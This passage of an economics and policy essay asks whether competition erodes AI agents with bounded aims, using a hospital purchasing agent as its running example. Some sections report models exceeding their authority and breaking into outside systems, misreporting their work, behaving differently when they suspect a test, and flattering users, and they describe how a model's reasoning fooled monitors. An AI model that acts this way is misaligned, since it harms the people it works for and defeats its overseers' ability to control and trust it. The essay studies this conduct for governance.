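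OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and the service exists to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues also studied Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers probably include more established firms. The share of Azure firms using several models in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these multi-model firms still used one model for more than 90 percent of their usage, which suggests that they were experimenting with the others. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure, so a firm with two models often had only one supplier. A hospital would probably behave more like these firms than like a start-up, and might try out a rival's purchasing agent for a long time before relying on it.

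A lower price attracts customers slowly, even when competitors offer the same model. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Estimates from OpenRouter imply that a host cutting its price by 10 percent gains only about 12 percent more usage in the short run.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. *The Price of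 Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Cheaper computing helps only some bounded designs. Suppose an agent checks every purchasing plan against a long list of safety criteria, which raises its computing bill from €1,000 to €10,000 a year. If computing prices fall 13-fold within a year, the extra €9,000 shrinks to about €700. But the ten-percent agent's disadvantage is €80,000 of savings that it never looked for, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that.

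### What protects a developer that loses sales

Friedman thought that a business that didn't maximize its returns would need outside money to survive. AI developers have had a great deal of it. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of that, but the remaining $10 billion is still a large loss, and Anthropic's rivals have also struggled to make a profit. According to reports that Tsai quotes, Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 percent of shareholder votes, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board. New shareholders who disliked a costly limit on the company's agents therefore couldn't outvote the founders.

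But investors who accept losses usually expect growth. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes executives calming major investors after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion, so the company needs rapid growth or more outside money. Unlike Alchian's firms, which only had to cover their costs, a company that has to keep growing has less room for a product that stops when it has done enough.

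Large parent companies have other income, so they could keep offering a bounded product that barely paid for itself. 张 notes that Alibaba and ByteDance can profit from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, which is harder for companies that only make models. But a cloud business sells more computing when agents keep working, so the parent might not want to offer a bounded product.

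Differences between products protect developers more dependably. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet the open-weight share of OpenRouter usage fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December. Many customers evidently pay far more for something the scores don't capture, perhaps privacy, support, a trusted brand or some unmeasured skill. Most usage also goes to models well below the top score, so customers often accept less capability for a lower price. A hospital might likewise pay extra for predictable restraint, but there seem to be no data on how much.

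Building that restraint to order may be a poor business. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue from private installations for customers such as government bodies and banks, at a gross margin of about 49 percent. Delivery and maintenance costs didn't fall much as the business grew, and private installations fell to 13.5 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 as Zhipu shifted towards standard cloud products. A hospital that wanted its own limit trained into an agent would be asking for the kind of work Zhipu has been moving away from.

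### Open models and editable instructions

Even if every closed developer sold only bounded agents, customers could use open-weight models instead. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind frontier models.

Suppose an open cost-minimizing agent can save a hospital €120,000 a year and the best closed one can save €180,000. A developer of closed models could sell an agent that stops at €150,000 and still beat the open agent. If the open agent improves the next year and can save €180,000, the bounded agent falls behind. Its developer would have to keep raising the target to stay ahead.

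Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because frontier developers' models are getting cheaper as well as better. That is a reasonable point about price, but a hospital that leaves a bounded agent to get bigger savings won't return just because that agent costs less to run.

A developer that publishes its weights quickly loses control of the market for its own model. 张 describes Zhipu's release of GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026. Other companies offered the model within hours, and by 15 September Zhipu had 26 competitors, eight of them cheaper. Its share of the model's usage on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent while total usage grew. If the model had come with a bounded aim, any of those hosts could have tried to remove that aim with further training. But open weights can also preserve a limit,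 because a hospital that downloaded the ten-percent agent can keep running it after the developer replaces it.

Many customers can change an agent's aim without changing its weights. If the aim is set in a prompt, as with the pricing agents that Bichler and colleagues tested, the hospital's finance director can delete the 10 percent target in a bad year and restore it after a syringe shortage. Concentration among developers then matters little, because even a monopolist's customers could choose their own targets.

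*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) describes demand for AI agents as derived demand, meaning that people want agents for what the agents can get them. Pressure on a hospital's purchasing agent may therefore come mostly from the hospital's own budget, whether the agent's developer has ten competitors or none. If the developer has trained a limit on the agent's aims into the model, the hospital's finance director has a reason to change supplier.

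### When one company sells both kinds of agent

A company can prosper while its bounded agents disappear. Suppose a developer sells the ten-percent agent and the cost minimizer at the same price, and 900 of its 1,000 hospitals switch from the first to the second. The developer's revenue, its market share and the HHI stay the same, but the ten-percent agent has lost most of its users. A developer could also go bankrupt while other companies kept hosting its bounded agent. The number of companies is also a poor guide to the variety of agents, since Demirer and colleagues found 651 models from 85 creators on OpenRouter by December 2025.

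When a developer sells both kinds of agent, how it charges affects which one it would rather promote. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). At €5 per million tokens, a cost minimizer that uses 2 billion tokens a year brings in €10,000. A ten-percent agent that reaches its target in March and stops might use 500 million and bring in €2,500. If the hospital paid a flat €10,000 a year for either agent, the developer would make more from the ten-percent agent because it would spend less on computing.

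## What developers did when restraint and user demand conflicted

How a developer charges affects which of its agents it promotes. Those agents' aims depend on the company's training data, user tests and release rules, all of which customers can influence without switching to a rival. OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 are the best-documented examples. The models involved had limits on their conduct rather than bounded aims, so these cases mainly show how a limit disappears or survives under pressure from users or competitors.

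### The thumbs-up button and GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with company rules. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

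The same thing could happen to a bounded aim. Suppose a developer trains the ten-percent agent on two signals. The first scores how well the agent follows its instructions, with 1 for stopping at 10 percent and 0.7 for carrying on. The second is user approval, which averages 0.5 for stopping and 0.9 for carrying on, because finance directors like bigger savings. If approval has weight *w* and instructions have weight 1 − *w*, stopping earns 1 − 0.5*w* and carrying on earns 0.7 + 0.2*w*. Once *w* exceeds about 0.43, carrying on would earn more, even though the developer still rewards obedience to the limit and nobody decided to remove it.

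OpenAI had a chance to catch the update's sycophancy before release. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company relied on the users' ratings and released the update. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that people in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version each day.

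Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and a day later it began restoring the previous version. User feedback contributed to that decision too. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many more people saw the update after release than during the trial. A thumbs-up also reflects only what a user thought just after reading an answer. Similarly, a finance director might rate a purchasing agent highly when the savings report arrives and learn about the empty syringe cupboard months later.

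Boudry could still call this breeding because OpenAI made the final decision, but it based much of that decision on users' ratings. OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. This gives restraint some protection from user demand, provided that testers notice when a model has lost it.

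### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. A week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

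OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, noting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates demand, because only subscribers could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. This small group had kept the old model available for six months, and OpenAI withdrew it once few enough of them were left.

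A few determined hospitals might keep the ten-percent agent on sale in the same way, but they might equally demand the return of a cost minimizer that its developer had withdrawn as unsafe.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

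The 5 percent goal was a limited target, but it applied to the company and didn't limit what ChatGPT would do to meet it. Counting daily users also puts an agent that finishes early at a disadvantage. The ten-percent agent might reach its target after 50 of the year's 250 working days and then stop. If 1,000 hospitals use it, it will average 200 daily users over the year, compared with 1,000 for a cost minimizer that works all year. A manager responsible for that figure would see an 80 percent shortfall, even though every hospital got the savings it asked for.

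Altman announced in the same month that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had imposed over mental health concerns, and would allow erotic content for verified adults from December. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed the erotic content indefinitely in March 2026, after staff raised safety concerns and age checks proved too unreliable. Investors had also objected, and the company was moving away from risky consumer products, so the decision is only partial evidence that OpenAI put restraint ahead of demand.

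### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had a more restrained model on the market. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company built a test of whether a model would go beyond what it was authorized to do when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

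Such a test can miss rare violations, but the improvement from 48 percent is large, and OpenAI achieved it in a model it also advertised as its most capable.

GPT-6.1 Astra lost some of this restraint. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was better than earlier models at completing hard tasks without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release on 28 September.

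Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had "improved on axes such as model laziness" but had fallen short on staying within its authority and reporting its work (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The comment about laziness may be the most relevant to bounded aims, because developers treat stopping too soon as a defect and train against it. Persistence and willingness to exceed authority could increase together, like the correlated traits in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, although evidence from one model can't establish a link. If they are linked, training against laziness could also weaken an agent's tendency to stop at a target.

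The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, and some early testers had the opposite complaint. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments too early and wrote confusing summaries. Eight minutes after launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer judged it basically unusable, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Other testers praised it for spotting problems that other models missed. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that he thought some reviewers had missed them.

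Nobody has shown that safety training caused the model to stop early, so the case doesn't establish that users disliked restraint. OpenAI was trying to reduce costs, and the new model cost less than a third as much per task as its predecessor, so it may have stopped early because OpenAI had trained it to use fewer tokens. Loops and muddled summaries also aren't forms of restraint. Still, a customer may be unable to tell a bounded agent that has reached its target from one that quit too soon unless the agent explains why it stopped.

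The new release also doesn't show that OpenAI solved both problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so Mowshowitz argues that an equal score probably means worse underlying behaviour.

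It is unclear whether restraint and user demand conflicted here. Customers have their own reasons to reject an agent that misreports its work, as Anthropic evidently believes. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.8's honesty at launch, saying the model was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, though it earned less on Vending-Bench. OpenAI was also under political pressure. Its August announcement that it would slow development came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't, as TechSpot noted.

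There seems to be no public estimate of what the cancellation cost. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement. At $40 billion a year, it takes in about $5.5 billion in that time, so each 1 percent of sales lost would have cost it about $55 million. It limited any loss by releasing two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra then ranked second on Artificial Analysis' general index, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, at 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI evidently survived the delay, but a limited target would reduce what an agent delivers for as long as the agent was on sale.

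### Whether behaviour specifications set bounded aims

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (September 2025) forbids the assistant to adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials. The *Model Spec* also requires the assistant to control side effects and, before working autonomously, to agree with the user on which subgoals it may pursue, what costs are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to stay "within the scope of what you've been asked and authorized to do", to prefer cautious options to drastic ones and not to seek power in unauthorized ways.

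These rules mostly limit where an agent's goals come from and what means it may use. They let the customer decide how much the agent tries to achieve, so both documents support bounded aims without requiring them. If the hospital asks for savings of 10 percent, an agent that follows either document should stop there or ask before going further. If the hospital asks it to cut costs as far as it can, the same agent becomes a cost minimizer, though it checks with a manager before dropping the backup syringe supplier.

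OpenAI's document comes closest to requiring a bounded aim in its rule that any agreed scope must include a time or condition after which the assistant stops unless someone authorizes it to continue. "Stop when savings reach 10 percent" would satisfy that rule, but so would "stop on 31 December", which would let the assistant pursue every possible saving until then.

A ban on independent goals does not keep an agent from acquiring resources. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in the four intrusions by its models. Yet during one of them, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency so that it could pay for a phone number. It needed the number to register an email address, and it needed the email address to complete its exercise. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Clearer limits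 might have helped with some models, since Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often in reruns that included signs that it lacked authorization.

An agent also needs a way to stop. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The ten-percent agent would be in a similar position if the purchasing software kept assigning it new savings to find and gave it no way to mark the task as finished.

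A specification affects the product a company sells only if training rewards following it and release tests check for compliance. The *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic April 2025 update. Anthropic's pre-release audits likewise did not reveal misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. A developer could publicly promise that its purchasing agent would respect every customer's target, but reward the agent in training for total savings and discover the contradiction only when a hospital complained.

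Customers can already limit how hard some agents work. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave users of its chat service a control for how much effort the model puts into an answer. Lower settings respond faster and use less of the customer's allowance, and this kind of limit sells because it saves money. But the control limits only computation and doesn't limit the objective, and the customer can raise it at any time.

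### What would separate choice from market pressure

In all of these cases, a company made the decision using information from its market. OpenAI used user ratings directly in training GPT-4o and decided on its release based on a trial with users. Daily user numbers became a goal for ChatGPT's staff. Market selection and developer choice are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations, because customers' reactions can change the next model long before any customers leave.

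The clearest evidence of independent choice would be a restraint that a company kept after measuring how many users it lost as a result. If a developer kept a limit that reduced its weekly users by 0.5 percent but dropped another that reduced them by 5 percent, its choices would be independent only up to a loss between those two figures. The developer would presumably accept a smaller loss if a rival caught up or money ran short.

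OpenAI could certainly make such measurements. Suppose 80 percent of users return each week, and the company gives about 51,000 people a restrained model and another 51,000 an unrestrained one. The standard error of the difference in return rates is a quarter of a percentage point, so the trial would usually reveal a loss of half a point or more. A company that sells purchasing agents to 1,000 hospitals could put only 500 in each group, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points, so it would probably miss any loss smaller than about 5 points. Developers with huge numbers of users can therefore detect and remove limits that cause much smaller losses than specialist developers could detect. A bounded agent might survive in a small market partly because its developer can't tell how much the limit reduces customer retention.

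No published case seems to meet this standard. The closest may be GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, which burdened legitimate users as well as criminals. OpenAI warned that they might mistakenly flag permitted work and slow, pause or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company released the model with those safeguards anyway. It also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say in either statement how many customers left, and a company that wants its rivals to accept similar rules has a reason to emphasize how much restraint hurts it.

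Restraint is also overrepresented in the public evidence because companies like to announce it. OpenAI told Axios first that it was expanding safety tests on Astra, and its head of safety systems gave interviews about the cancelled model. But it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it published a full account only after the update had failed. If developers tightened and loosened their agents' limits equally often, but announced 80 percent of the tightenings and 10 percent of the loosenings, there would be eight announced tightenings for every announced loosening.

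Altman's announcement about relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions is one exception. A company may also disclose a looser rule in a longer update and leave critics to point it out. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a revised OpenAI safety framework that made previously mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. That promise covers only formal safety requirements, so it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to report a change in the weight of a reward signal, which is how GPT-4o lost its restraint.

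## Agreements and standards that could protect bounded designs

A developer that limits its agents loses fewer customers if its rivals accept the same limit. Suppose two developers sell purchasing agents to hospitals and agree to keep the 10 percent limit. In each contract season, or round, they earn €3 million each if both keep the limit. If one secretly removes it, that developer earns €5 million and the other earns nothing. If both remove it, they compete for the same hospitals and earn €1 million each.

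In a single round, removing the limit pays better whatever the rival does. Over many rounds, the rival can retaliate. Say each developer will drop its own limit for good once it catches the other cheating, and let δ, the discount factor, be what a euro of profit next round is worth today. A developer that keeps the limit earns 3/(1 − δ) in total, and one that cheats earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it pays at least as well if

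3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheater collects €5 million three times before the rival responds. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79.

### Fast releases and hidden aims

Suppose a developer values profit a year from now at 80 percent of profit today. Cheating then pays only if it stays secret for more than 3.1 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8), however many products the developer releases in that time. Fast iteration undermines an agreement by making developers value next year's profit less. If a short lead could settle who wins the market, a developer might value next year's profit at only 25 percent of today's, and its rival would have to notice the cheating within six months to deter it. A lead can also make cheating more profitable. If a developer earned €9 million a round by being the only one to cheat, δ would have to be at least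 0.75 to deter cheating, or 0.91 with a three-round delay in detection.

Hidden aims make cheating slower to detect and also cause false alarms. If each round brings a 5 percent chance that one developer wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, the agreement will more likely than not collapse within 14 rounds. If the developers instead threaten to drop the limit for only two rounds, the agreement survives such mistakes but requires a δ of at least 0.62 even when detection is immediate.

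A regulator could replace retaliation with fines. An expected fine of €2 million cancels the gain from cheating on a rival that keeps the agreement. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be €8 million.

### What current rules cover

No major agreement or law seems to limit how much an agent may try to achieve. Most deal with testing, disclosure and security.

| | What it covers | How breaches come to light | Penalty |
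|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** (industry body, 2023) | Shared safety research and warnings about threats | Members' own disclosures | Mainly reputation |
| **Seoul commitments** (2024) | Published risk thresholds and safety plans | Outsiders compare companies' plans with their conduct | Mainly reputation |
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** (2025) | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | Reports to the EU's AI Office, which can demand more information | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
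| **California's SB 53** (2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Incident reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **NIST's work on agent standards** (2026) | Agents' security, identity and ability to work together | No inspections | None |
| **White House accord** (2026) | Internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | Auditors whom the companies hire | None announced |

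The EU code comes closest to addressing an agent's aims. Its safety chapter lists a model's tendencies, including power-seeking and harmful resistance to having its goals changed, among the possible sources of risk. A developer could still satisfy this part of the code with an agent built to minimize costs, provided the developer showed that the agent didn't seek power and that it let people correct it.

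California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer wrote a limit on its agents' aims into its framework, the state could enforce that limit, but only until the developer revised the framework. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since 2023, five in 2026. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million. For OpenAI, which takes in $40 billion a year, the EU maximum of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.2 billion.

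NIST, the US standards agency, could help bounded designs indirectly by setting a standard way to identify agents, which might provide the outside confirmation that strategic delegation needs. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard hosted by the Linux Foundation, governs how agents connect to tools and data but leaves their objectives to whoever deploys them.

The newest of these arrangements is a White House accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).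 According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The US government may already have a stronger sanction. The Center for American Progress argues that President Trump controls when companies may release powerful models, through what amounts to a licensing regime that Congress never explicitly authorized. If the government held back a model, the developer would lose far more than it would pay in fines under SB 53. But the think tank describes the process as nearly secret, and a developer that can't see what its rivals had to promise has little reason to trust that they face the same limit.

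### Clauses about competitors

Some companies make their safety commitments conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework has a clause about rivals without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's presents its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. Such clauses resemble the threat to retaliate in the repeated game. They could deter a rival that wants the safeguards to last, but not one that never cared about them.

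Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

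In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises about competitors. The first two concern highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety, again delaying if necessary. Third, if one competitor adopts a better safeguard and Anthropic could bear the burden of doing the same, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

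None of the three requires a delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Competition makes restraint hardest in that situation, and the leading developers are already close rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A developer that made the same promises about the 10 percent limit would keep the limit while it was far ahead or while every rival had one, but could drop it as soon as one close rival did.

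Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including a promise not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Someone at Anthropic who supports the change replies, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself more tightly. If the reply is right, the old promise was weaker than it looked, which is a reason to discount similar promises about agents' aims.

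Anthropic has ways to detect its own breaches of the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the results were safe. The board that receives the updates can also approve changes to the policy.

### Agreeing to go slower

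Anthropic would prefer rules that apply to everyone. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively (Quartz, 2026). According to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development to assess risk* (2026), a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, so developers need to be able to verify that others have slowed. Anthropic repeated its support for "coordinated, verifiable" pacing after investigating its models' intrusions into outside systems.

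Support for this idea spread quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support work on the missing tools. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

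These proposals concern how fast developers build more capable models, so an industry that followed them could still sell only maximizers. They might help bounded designs anyway, because a developer that doesn't expect to be overtaken within months can give more weight to next year's profit. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier scheme in which every frontier developer pauses certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Developers could apply the same rule to overreach. If one company's agent deleted a live database, all of them would restrict deletion, so the first company to act wouldn't be the only one with a slower product.

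### Antitrust law

Customers could sue over such an agreement, and some already have. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action by paying subscribers, who argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of what they buy. They don't object to companies slowing down individually. The suit dates most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed with it. These are only allegations, but they suggest that even public statements of conditional restraint carry some legal risk.

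An agreement to sell only bounded agents might be easier to argue against than a research slowdown, because the loss it causes is easier to calculate. Each hospital could point to the €80,000 a year that a cost minimizer would have saved it.

Amodei proposes that the government mediate talks between the labs, or at least enable them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. This suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how restrained their agents should be could easily go on to discuss prices. A law that set limits on agent designs would avoid most of the problem, because developers would be obeying a rule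 instead of agreeing on one. Hospitals could also demand bounded agents in their contracts without any agreement among the sellers.

### Checking an aim from outside

Auditors can check some parts of a bounded design fairly easily. If the target is in the agent's instructions, the developer can let an auditor read them and confirm that the agent has the same instructions in every hospital. If training instilled the target, an auditor can check whether the reward stopped rising at 10 percent. But the agent may have learned something other than what the developer intended the reward to teach.

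An auditor could also test the agent's behaviour by letting it reach its target and then offering it another easy saving. If the agent declines in all 300 trials, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would accept less than 1 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That holds only for situations like the test, and only if the agent behaves the same when it suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be, even for a developer with full access, to determine why a model acted as it did. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as evidence of what it believed. But when Anthropic later edited the record to make the environment look more real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It more readily acknowledged possible harm when told that no outside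 observer would see its answers. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic searched the training data and found no single root cause. An outside auditor would usually have less access, though the evaluation group METR obtained wide access to transcripts and staff for its inquiry.

Computing power is easier to inspect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and publish audited totals. In their example, pacing cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

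Logs of computing use could help enforce a limit on an agent's effort, though they don't show what the agent is trying to do. A purchasing agent that reaches its target in March and stops should use almost no computing power in April. An auditor who saw steady use all year would know to ask why. This check could miss an agent that exceeded its target while using little computing power, for example by cancelling a supplier in one email.

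### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among a few companies leaves customers free to go elsewhere. If outsiders' unrestricted agents reduce the profit from mutual restraint from €3 million to €2 million and leave the other payoffs unchanged, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.75 instead of 0.5. If that profit fell below €1 million, the agreement would fail however patient the companies were.

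China is the usual example of a competitor outside such an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports fears that a slowdown by US labs alone would give China the lead, partly through open-weight models that no company or government controls. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That argument is reasonable for capabilities but doesn't apply to aims, because a foreign developer can remove a 10 percent target without copying anything.

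*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check. Tracking chips would not reveal whether an open-weight purchasing agent still stopped at 10 percent after someone retrained it.

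For many bounded designs, a rule for users would work better than a rule for developers. A health ministry could require every purchasing agent in its hospitals to work to an approved target and keep a backup syringe supplier, wherever the agent came from. Trading regulators did something similar when they made brokers check orders regardless of who wrote the customer's algorithm. Rules for users wouldn't cover an agent that trades with its own funds from a country without such rules.

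### The aviation comparison

Aviation regulators have long dealt with competitors that could each save money by being less careful, and they certify every aircraft type before it carries passengers. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) argues that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the former homeland security official Nick Reese suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Both standards are thresholds, so a hospital that bought AI purchasing agents that way would pay for savings of 10 percent and a full stockroom, and give no extra credit for saving 18 percent.

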